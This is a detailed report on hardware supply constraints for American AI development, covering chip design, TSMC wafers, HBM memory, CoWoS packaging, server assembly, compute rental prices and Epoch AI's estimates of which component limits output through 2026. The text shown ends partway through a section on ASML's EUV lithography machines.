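# Hardware Supply Constraints and the Pace of American AI Development

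## How an AI chip is made and who supplies its parts

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that modern artificial intelligence requires. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from video-game hardware), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two-thirds of the computing power. Four of the five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American, and the fifth, Huawei, is Chinese. The American companies do not manufacture their own chips but depend on a few suppliers whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Those suppliers depend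 on machines from the Netherlands.

AI companies use the chips for training and inference. Training creates a model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. Grunewald and Phenicie note in *How AI Chips Are Made* that OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Inference runs the finished model for users, and it has overtaken training as the dominant workload, according to Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026).

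AI chips differ greatly in power, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, measured by the peak number of 8-bit arithmetic operations it can perform each second. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, 2025), it takes about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match an H100, or about sixteen of Google's old TPU v3 chips. The unit measures only arithmetic, but the speed of a running model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Arithmetic capacity and the capacity to run models can therefore grow at very different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

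### Pace and lead

"American AI leadership" has two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean how quickly American frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produce more capable models, or how far ahead they are of everyone else, especially labs in China.

A hardware shortage can slow American AI development without reducing the American share of new chips. Suppose a fault in the supply chain cuts the world's output of AI chips by a fifth, and every buyer loses the same fraction. American labs would train smaller models than they had planned, or train them later, but their share of the new chips would not change. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A shortage that affected both countries equally would leave that ratio at about seven to one.

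Huawei produces its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to the Taiwanese factories that everyone else uses. A shortage in one chain need not affect the other, so evidence that scarce hardware slows American labs does not by itself show that it will make them lose their lead.

This report uses two measures of the American lead: each country's share of computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, and how far the best American models are ahead of the best ones from elsewhere. The two can differ because capacity is an input and models are a result. A lab with few chips may catch up through better methods, and a lab with many may use them badly.

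### Design in the United States

Nvidia's B300, part of its Blackwell generation, is a useful example of how an AI chip gets from design to data center. Engineers at Nvidia, which is headquartered in Santa Clara, California, design the chip. The *Business* section of Nvidia's annual filing for fiscal 2026 describes the company as "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories, or fabs. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees work in research and development.

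Engineers first decide what the chip should do, then write a detailed model of its circuit logic, and then use specialized software to turn that model into a physical layout. They simulate the design along the way because errors found later are expensive. Grunewald and Phenicie, citing people who know the process, estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. This is roughly consistent with Google's early TPUs, whose generations came 15 to 27 months apart.

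Engineers design a chip for one process node, a generation of chipmaking technology. They base the layout on rules and data the manufacturer supplies for that node, so a company whose manufacturer is fully booked cannot just send the same files to another.

Google and Amazon design their AI chips with partners. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom, another American chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from Marvell and Alchip.

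### The processor wafer

Nearly all of these designs go to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced capacity (5 nanometers and below) at about 90%. The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any feature on the chip. The B300 is made with a process from TSMC's 5-nanometer family, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use the 3-nanometer process, N3.

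Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. The fab processes the whole disc at once and later cuts it into separate chips, called dies. One wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies, and TSMC charges about $18,500 for the type of wafer used for the B300. Intel's newest fab, in Arizona, can start processing more than 10,000 wafers a week.

To put a pattern on the wafer, the fab coats it with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, which works much like a stencil. It develops the coating, etches away the material that the coating leaves exposed, and washes off the remaining coating. Then it deposits another layer and begins again. The full sequence has hundreds of steps, and a fault in any of them can ruin a die. Epoch estimates that 50 to 85% of dies at advanced nodes pass their tests, with larger dies failing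 more often. This is a problem for AI chips, whose dies are about as large as the printing machines can expose at once.

The fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns. The Dutch company ASML developed the technology. Its machines make the light by shooting out droplets of molten tin at 70 meters per second and hitting each one with two laser pulses. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the latest machines print details as small as 8 nanometers, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Each of these machines weighs about 165 tons. No other company makes EUV machines, and ASML shipped only 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

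Semiconductor wafers spend an average of 12 weeks in the fab, and those made with advanced processes spend 14 to 20 weeks, according to EMSNow, an electronics trade outlet. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, but its plant near Phoenix, Arizona, now produces Blackwell wafers in volume.

### Memory

A processor this fast would be idle much of the time if it had to wait for data from ordinary memory. The standard working memory in computers and phones is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), and a typical laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of it. AI chips instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM dies stacked on top of one another and linked by vertical connections through the silicon. The stacks sit right beside the processor. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, while the H200, two models earlier, had 141 gigabytes.

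Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. But as of mid-2026, Micron's HBM came from fabs in Taiwan and Japan, and no plant in the United States made or packaged any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The same three companies also supply memory for smartphones, cars and game consoles.

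Memory is made in a separate production cycle that runs in parallel with the processor's. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says semiconductor manufacturing cycles take from 12 weeks to more than six months. To keep the chip on schedule, the finished memory stacks must be on hand in time for the next step.

### Packaging in Taiwan

After TSMC finishes a wafer, testing it and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. The next step is packaging, which for most of the industry's history was the easy part and meant putting a die in a protective case with connectors. AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins several dies into one unit.

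TSMC's packaging method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In a B300, two large processor dies and eight memory stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that there is no easy substitute because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a kind of miniature circuit board that comes mainly from Japan and Taiwan. If the packaging fails, TSMC must discard the processor dies and memory too. This happens to 1–5% of units with the older, simpler version of CoWoS and a somewhat higher share with the version Blackwell uses.

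All of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, so a Blackwell die made in Arizona flies about 7,000 miles for packaging before it can go into a server. Nvidia's *Annual Review* lists advanced packaging with the contractors Amkor and SPIL as part of American production that has already "begun" and will ramp up over the coming year. That is hard to reconcile with the dates in Tom's Hardware. Amkor's first Arizona factory should start production in early 2028 and SK Hynix's memory-packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of that year, while TSMC has promised its own packaging in Arizona only "before 2029". Construction schedules are easier to check than corporate summaries, and if these hold, every Blackwell chip will have gone through Taiwan.

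Packaging, final assembly and testing take about 8 weeks. In its analysis of the parts used in 2025's chips, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. These two lags matter most for the supply of AI chips. The memory must be available when packaging begins, so it also has to be made at least 8 weeks before the chip ships.

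The 16-week figure is less certain than the 8-week one. Epoch's *FAQ* uses 12 weeks for the processor, and its *Methodology* uses 10, counted from when the wafer is finished. These figures are closer than they look. If a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and ships 10 weeks after it is finished, the whole process takes 24 to 30 weeks, and TSMC is still working on the wafer 16 weeks before shipment.

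For a chip that shipped on December 1, 2026, the wafer probably entered the fab between early May and mid-June, the dies were being fabricated in mid-August, and packaging began in early October. If orders surge in the autumn, starting more wafers then is too late for Nvidia to deliver the chips that year. It has to commit in advance, and its annual filing describes placing non-cancellable orders earlier than usual, paying premiums, and making deposits to reserve capacity.

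### Servers and installation

Manufacturers usually mount 72 finished B300s in a rack with 36 general-purpose processors and the equipment that links them all. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn (also known as Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron do most of this assembly. Each rack costs around $3 million to $4 million. Nvidia counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries that contribute components to the rack's successor, the Vera Rubin, including 25 in Taiwan.

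Some of this work is moving to the United States, where Foxconn is building a plant in Houston and Wistron is building one in Fort Worth. The plants will assemble racks using chips packaged in Taiwan. Assembly is quick compared with the earlier steps, and Nvidia says its Vera Rubin design has cut the time to assemble one compute tray from hours to a minute. The racks must also pass a stress test, called burn-in, before they ship to the customer.

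The pace of installation depends on the size of the project. The drug company Eli Lilly's system of just over 1,000 Blackwell chips took four months to assemble, which Nvidia (2026) presents as fast. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centers, and they install far more chips. Josh You and colleagues estimate that the number of Trainium2 chips at two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, rose from 750,000 in June 2025 to about 1.3 million in January 2026. The January total is close to 870,000 H100-equivalents.

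Most estimates of computing capacity start from sales, but a chip that Nvidia has sold may not be in use for weeks or months. Each chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, and it stays in a warehouse until its owner has a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it.

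## How demand for AI becomes demand for parts, and which part runs short

When a frontier lab releases a better model, customers use it for more work and pay the lab more. The lab then needs more computing capacity, which it usually rents from a hyperscaler or from a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI chips (a "neocloud"). Many of these contracts run for years, which gives the cloud company a reason to build data centers and order servers. Chip designers then book wafers, memory and packaging months before the servers are due.

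Revenue at the labs can grow very quickly. Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualized revenue in February 2026 alone, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. They attribute the growth to the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and think the company would have added more with more computing power.

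The hyperscalers' capital spending (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, has grown with this demand. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their combined plans for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October, and Fitzgerald thinks spending will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut points to short supply rather than weak demand. Alphabet and Microsoft both reported strong cloud growth that month, as Miller noted in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (2026).

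About 65% of Alphabet's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capex for 2026.

Chip orders have followed spending. The market research firm TrendForce expects manufacturers to ship nearly 2.8 million AI servers in 2026, about 30% more than in 2025. Its *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) also notes that Nvidia has raised its target for high-end GPUs. Server shipments are growing more slowly than spending, partly because newer servers hold more expensive chips.

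A lack of money could limit purchases before a shortage of parts does. Over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald's four companies had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a projection from June 2026 that capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing or selling shares. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

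### Why agents use so much more computing than chat

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A model does a full round of calculation for every token it writes. A chatbot might answer a question with 500 tokens, and the chips are then free for other users while the person reads the reply.

An AI agent can keep working without waiting for a person to read each reply. It makes a plan, opens some files, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. In a hypothetical example, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second for three hours produces 540,000 tokens, about as many as in a thousand chat replies. One person can run several agents at once.

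Agents also need a lot of memory. At each step the model takes into account everything it has read and written so far. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores their results, usually in the HBM beside the processor, and these take up more space as the job goes on. The programs an agent runs mostly need ordinary processors, and Chiam and colleagues expect data centers to install more of these for each AI chip over time.

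Meta has called its agent, Muse, "very compute-intensive to run", but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Whether savings like this reduce the demand for chips depends on how much more people use the cheaper product. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that usage has surged so far, but customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial technology company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most are slowing their spending the fastest.

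A lab's revenue is an unreliable guide to how many chips it needs. If customers use three times as many tokens and the price of each token falls by two-thirds, the lab's revenue stays the same. If the price fell because each token now takes a third of the computing, the lab needs no more chips. But if a price war caused the drop, it needs three times as many, with no extra revenue to pay for them. Phillips describes both cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, so the number of chips needed is probably somewhere between these two cases.

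### What it costs to rent a chip

Cloud companies quote rents per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. Rents respond to demand much faster than factory output does, so they are useful for judging whether computing is scarce.

The average rent for an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 by late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Some decline is normal as a chip ages, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. But the middle half of one-year contracts rose from between $1.45 and $1.95 an hour in October 2025 to between $2.00 and $2.70 by March 2026. From February 2026, customers could not rent an H100 on demand, without a contract. The H100 was a four-year-old design by then, and it is hard to explain the rise in rent unless customers could not get enough newer chips.

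The average rent hardly moved during those months and was still $2.80 in March. SemiAnalysis calculates it hourly from the posted prices of many cloud companies, giving the hyperscalers the most weight. Posted prices don't reflect customers who find nothing to rent, so the average can stay flat in a severe shortage. The contract figures are more informative here. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, they come from a survey of neoclouds and their customers, which the firm checks against actual transactions, including some it helped arrange.

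Phillips reports that rents rose over 2026 as a whole, but by the end of November there were signs that the trend was reversing. SpaceX rents out capacity in its own AI data centers. Parekh (2026), in the personal newsletter post *AI*, reports that it cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, apparently per hour, and that Anthropic handed some chips back. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers also describe AI startups quietly trying to get rid of capacity they had committed to.

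These reports are recent and anecdotal, and $11 is still about three times the $3.68 that SemiAnalysis listed for a B200 in April, although the contract terms may differ. But the reports fit with the slowdown in customers' spending. If rents keep falling through the winter, that would be better evidence of a glut than the hyperscalers' spending plans are of a shortage, because those plans reflect decisions made months ago.

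### The part that sets output

Each AI chip needs a certain amount of processor wafer, memory and packaging, and extra wafers cannot make up for missing memory. The number of chips that the industry can make is therefore the smallest of the numbers that each input allows:

chips = minimum of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip, memory ÷ memory per chip, packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

Suppose that in one year there are enough wafers for 10 million chips, enough packaging for 8 million and enough memory for 6 million. The industry can make only 6 million chips, because memory is the limiting part. If TSMC expands packaging by 30%, there is enough packaging for 10.4 million chips, but output stays at 6 million. If the memory makers instead expand by 50%, there is enough memory for 9 million chips, but output rises only to 8 million, because packaging is now the limit.

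Demand can also limit production. If customers in this example want only 5 million chips at the going price, none of the three parts is limiting, no matter how few companies make each one.

The amount of each part that a chip needs also changes between designs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and a B300 has 288, so the memory for 36 H100s is enough for only 10 B300s. A change of design can make memory the limiting part even while memory makers are producing more than ever. But a designer that cannot get enough memory can put less of it on each chip and accept slower performance.

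### How Epoch AI measured the use of each part

Epoch AI estimated who bought which parts, because no company publishes a list. Its study covers the chips of four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and three parts: HBM, CoWoS packaging and "advanced logic" wafers, meaning processor wafers from the 3-nanometer and 5-nanometer families.

Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each company sold. Nvidia and AMD report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch splits that revenue among chip models and divides each model's share by an estimated price. The count for Google's TPUs requires more guesswork. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch started from the $10.7 billion that Broadcom expected to earn from AI chips in roughly the same period, subtracted 40% for networking products and assumed that 85% of the remainder came from TPUs. This gave about 441,000 TPUs, with a plausible range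 from 261,000 to 628,000.

To allow for manufacturing lags, Epoch assigns each chip's parts to the earlier quarter when factories probably used them. It also counts unsold chips, including more than 600,000 Nvidia H20s that American export restrictions stranded in April 2025 and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of that year.

Epoch then converts chips into parts. For wafers, it divides the number of finished chips by the number of processors that fit on a wafer, then adjusts for processors that fail testing or packaging. For memory, it multiplies the number of chips by the gigabytes on each one and the price per gigabyte, and again adjusts for packaging failures. If 5% of packages failed, for example, a million finished B300s would require about 303 million gigabytes of HBM, although they contain only 288 million.

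Epoch then compares these amounts with the world's total supply, which it also has to estimate:

- **Wafers:** TSMC reports its revenue from each process node. It earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each that is 400,000 wafers, and Epoch adds about a ninth for other manufacturers.
- **Packaging:** TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch uses analysts' figures for the end of each year (35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 65,000–75,000 in 2025) and assumes steady growth in between.
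- **Memory:** Micron put the whole HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch splits these totals into quarters using the memory makers' own revenue and their estimated market shares.

Many of these inputs are uncertain. A 3-nanometer wafer, for example, might cost $17,000 or $22,000. To measure the effect of this uncertainty, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 10,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. It reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

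Epoch AI has published two versions of the annual results. The original estimate treats 2025 as a single period, and the later one works quarter by quarter.

| Part | Four designers' share of 2025 supply, original estimate | Later estimate | Their spending, 2024 | Their spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | over 90% | about 90% | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | over 90% | about 87% | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
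| Advanced logic wafers | about 12% | about 10% | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other components | – | – | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | – | – | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

The two wafer estimates are closer than they look, because both imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers. The original version compared that number with production from September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC made fewer wafers than it did over the calendar year.

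These numbers are uncertain, partly because the companies do not reveal what their inventories contain and Epoch takes most chip specifications from analysts and press reports. Epoch also leaves out any inventory of Google's and Amazon's chips, so it probably underestimates their use of parts. The simulation draws each uncertain input separately, so it would not reveal an error that affected several inputs at once.

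Epoch's results agree well with other estimates. For example, Epoch puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, and TrendForce puts it at 68%. The agreement is somewhat less reassuring for packaging, because Epoch takes its capacity figures from TrendForce and the trade site SemiWiki, then checks its results partly against SemiWiki's market shares. Even so, no plausible error could close the gap between 10% and 90%.

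### From packaging to memory

The quarterly figures show the shortage moving from one part to another. Packaging was the scarcest part in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter and 99% in the first. TSMC expanded its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% from the second quarter of 2025 onward.

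By contrast, the four designers' share of the world's HBM purchases rose from roughly two-thirds throughout 2024 to 85% in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% in the last. One cause was a new generation of chips with far more memory on each. Nvidia's purchases of HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market only doubled. Epoch AI calculates that memory made up 63% of the four designers' component costs by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

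The other cause was the loss of Chinese buyers. The United States restricted HBM exports to China from the end of December 2024, and Chinese companies stocked up beforehand. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. Epoch's data includes these purchases in the memory that the four American designers did not buy. That memory was about 36% of the total for the quarter, and its share fell to 15% once the restrictions were in force.

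The quarterly estimates are less reliable than the annual totals. Supply and demand for packaging were so close in early 2025 that many of the simulation's runs had the four designers using more than TSMC could produce, which is impossible. The 97% figure for memory depends heavily on Nvidia's inventory at the end of the year. But the general sequence does not depend on any one quarter, and it matches what suppliers reported at the time.

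### Why a high share is not proof of a shortage

The four designers would use most of the world's CoWoS and HBM even in a glut, because almost nobody else needs them, so their large share is not evidence of a shortage. The American share can also rise without any growth in American demand, as it would have when Chinese companies stopped buying HBM.

A part was limiting if buyers wanted more of it and could not get it, and there is quite a lot of evidence of this for 2025. TSMC's chief executive said repeatedly that CoWoS was sold out, and SK Hynix and Micron had both sold all the HBM they could make that year. Suppliers have an interest in sounding sold out when they negotiate prices, so buyers' offers are more convincing evidence. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and even for the EUV machines for them.

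A part can also be scarce when AI accounts for only a small share of demand for it. TSMC's advanced fabs were very busy in 2025, mainly with chips for phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those other customers, so wafers were a less strict limit than packaging or memory.

If the four designers had 10% of the world's advanced wafers and wanted to make 50% more chips, they would need another 5% of the supply, or about one in every eighteen wafers that other customers were using. In early 2025, however, they already had 99% of the packaging capacity, so taking the rest would have let them make only 1% more chips. Any further growth had to wait for TSMC to install more equipment.

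The AI companies could also afford to outbid phone makers. Wafers made up only about 13% of what the four designers spent on components in 2025, so paying 50% more for them would have raised the total by about 7%. TSMC also has reasons to favor AI customers, according to Chiam and colleagues. AI chips are large and need complicated packaging, so they sell for more, and they account for most of TSMC's growth, while the phone market is hardly growing.

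AI companies can gain only so much supply by outbidding other customers. Each chip design fits only one manufacturing process, and other customers already have orders in place. As AI companies take more of the supply, less remains to bid away from others. HBM supply is a little more flexible than its 97% share suggests, because memory makers can convert lines that now produce ordinary DRAM.

### The limit in 2026

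Epoch's data stop at the end of 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was easing and TSMC's N3 wafers had become one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. All the main families of AI chips were moving to N3 at about the same time, and they expected AI to take nearly 60% of its output that year. They ranked memory next. In May, Epoch expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and wafers to become a more serious problem over the next few years. The two groups disagree about which part is scarcer, but both expect wafers and memory to be in short supply at the same time.

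The suppliers' planning makes this more likely. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around its supply of N3 wafers. It has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it will not have the wafers to make. If the other suppliers plan the same way, no part will be abundant for long, and a company that expands the supply of just one part will soon run into the limit on another.

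## Processor wafers and the machines that print them

TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, began earning revenue in 2023 and was used mainly for phone and personal computer chips until 2026. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, Qualcomm and MediaTek for Android phone chips, and Intel for some laptop chips. Most AI chips were made on the older 5-nanometer family, so AI companies and phone makers were largely buying different wafers.

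Then nearly all the AI chip designers moved to N3 at about the same time. As Chiam and colleagues explain, Nvidia is switching from a 5-nanometer process for Blackwell to N3 for Rubin. Google moved first, with its TPU v7, and is keeping the next version on N3. The first wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 entered the fabs in early 2026. AMD's MI350X already uses N3, and its successor, the MI400, combines N3 dies with dies made on N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process.

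Much of the equipment around the AI chips needs N3 too. Nvidia uses it for Vera, the general-purpose processor in Rubin racks, and for the switches that link the GPUs. Rubin racks also need 3-nanometer chips to drive their optical cables.

### How much of N3 goes to AI

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected AI's share of N3 output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's original estimate that AI chips used about 12% of advanced wafers is not directly comparable. It covers 2025, when most AI chips were still on the 5-nanometer family, and measures their share of the combined 3- and 5-nanometer supply. Epoch also counts only accelerators, while SemiAnalysis includes general-purpose processors and network chips for AI servers.

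A rough calculation makes the two easier to compare. Epoch estimates that TSMC supplied 400,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. If AI takes 58% of that, it would use about 930,000 N3 wafers in 2026. That is about 23% of Epoch's combined supply for 2025, which was roughly 4 million wafers, and it excludes the wafers for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. Most of the gap between 12% and 60% therefore comes from different definitions, but AI's use of advanced wafers has probably also at least doubled.

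The forecast for 2027 needs some care because phone makers are moving their newest chips to N2, which would raise AI's share of N3 even if AI companies bought no more wafers than before.

TSMC's results since March are consistent with a shortage. N3 contributed 30% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter and 33% in the third, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* and the company's figures. Total revenue rose 16% between those quarters. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, N3 revenue grew by about 28% in three months, although higher prices may explain some of this. Even so, in September *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that N3 and N2 were still in short supply. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen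 or narrow, Yicai reported, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded.

### What it takes to add capacity

To build a new fab, contractors first put up a building and then construct a cleanroom inside it, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers and the floor isolates the machines from vibration. Chiam and colleagues identify cleanroom space as the immediate limit on N3 production, because TSMC cannot install more machines without it. They expected the space to fall short of demand for two years.

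The machines come next, and a shortage of one type can delay the whole production line. Engineers connect each machine to power, gases, chemicals and vacuum pumps, then calibrate it and check that it gives the same results as the others.

After that, the fab has to reach a good yield, the proportion of dies that work. Engineers run wafers, look for faults, adjust the process and try again. At 14 to 20 weeks per wafer, a team that waited for finished wafers would get only about three rounds of results a year. Teams learn faster by testing parts of the process separately, but some faults show up only in a complete chip. The first version of TSMC's N3 process had poor yields and cost too much, and more customers adopted N3 only after TSMC introduced a simpler version.

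A company with enough money can order machines early, pay builders to work at night and build several fabs at once, but it still has to finish a cleanroom before installing machines and run a line before improving its yield. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC's Wei said that a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to reach mass production. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a new generation of technology takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production.

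TSMC's spending in 2026 will do little for that year's chip supply. The company plans to invest $60–64 billion this year, 70–80% of it in advanced processes, after a period of more cautious investment. *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese transcript of its October earnings call, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once that process has reached its target. It is making an exception for N3 and now plans four new fabs.

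| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Built, installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | In progress | 2028 |

The additional fab in Tainan is due to start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, far sooner than Wei's general estimate of three to five years. TSMC already runs N3 in the same city, so it has trained staff nearby and a process with a known yield. It may also have begun preparing the site before the announcement. An experienced company can save time, but even this fab will not add to supply before 2028.

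### More wafers from the same fabs

TSMC is trying to get more output from its existing fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run at over 100% of their capacity in the second half of 2026. A line can exceed its official capacity because that figure is based on a certain speed and amount of downtime, and engineers can improve on both. TSMC also does some steps for N3 wafers in other fabs with spare capacity.

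TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to make N3 wafers. The two generations use many similar machines, so this is much quicker than building a fab. The revenue figures are consistent with such a shift. The 5-nanometer share of revenue fell from 33% to 28% between the second and third quarters, as 5-nanometer revenue stayed roughly flat while N3 revenue grew quickly.

Converting machines helps Nvidia make more Rubins, but it hurts AI companies by leaving less capacity for Blackwells, which still use the 5-nanometer family. TSMC can limit that loss by moving some 5-nanometer work onto 7-nanometer lines, and it describes sharing capacity among all three generations.

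Phone makers' move to N2 could also free N3 wafers. TSMC started making N2 chips in volume in the fourth quarter of 2025, and N2's share of its wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The company expects its N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. But AI chip designers, starting with AMD, are also moving to N2, so they may soon compete with phone makers for that capacity.

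### Taking wafers from smartphones

AI companies could also get N3 wafers if people bought fewer phones. Phone makers had placed orders for 2026 expecting sales to grow slightly, according to Chiam and colleagues. By March, expensive memory was raising phone prices, and there were signs that sales would instead fall by somewhat more than 10%.

Phones were expected to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If TSMC moved 5% of these wafers to AI, it could make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs or 300,000 more TPU v7s. If it moved 25%, it could make about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

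The Rubin estimate looks low. A quarter of 437,000 wafers is about 109,000, so 700,000 GPUs is about 6.4 per wafer. The largest die that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure measures 26 by 33 millimeters, and about 60 of these fit on a wafer. A Rubin has two processor dies of about this size, so a wafer with no defects would supply about 30 GPUs. At a yield of 50%, the bottom of Epoch's range for advanced processes, it would supply about 15.

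Chiam and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have included the other N3 chips that a Rubin needs, such as its share of the Vera processors and the switches. If these took as much silicon as the GPU, and half of all dies failed, one wafer would supply seven or eight GPUs. That is close to 6.4, but the assumptions are pessimistic. If a wafer instead supplies 15 GPUs, the same 109,000 wafers would make 1.6 million Rubins.

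Even 700,000 Rubins, at 288 gigabytes each, would need about 200 million gigabytes of HBM. Chiam and colleagues warn that customers would quickly have to look for more HBM. The transfer would not be immediate either, because a new wafer takes roughly six months to become a finished AI chip.

Phone orders show little sign of collapsing so far. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter and then rose 10% in the third, to almost $10 billion. Phone makers could still be giving up N3 wafers to other customers while spending more on N2. A seasonal rise before new phones launch would also be normal.

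### EUV machines

For AI companies to get more wafers without taking them from other customers, fabs need more machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are probably the hardest to get, since only ASML makes them.

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The light reflects off a patterned mask, and a series of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto a small area of the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer and exposes the next area. The wafer has to return to the machine for every layer that needs EUV, so a chip with 20 such layers takes 20 times as much machine time as a chip with one.

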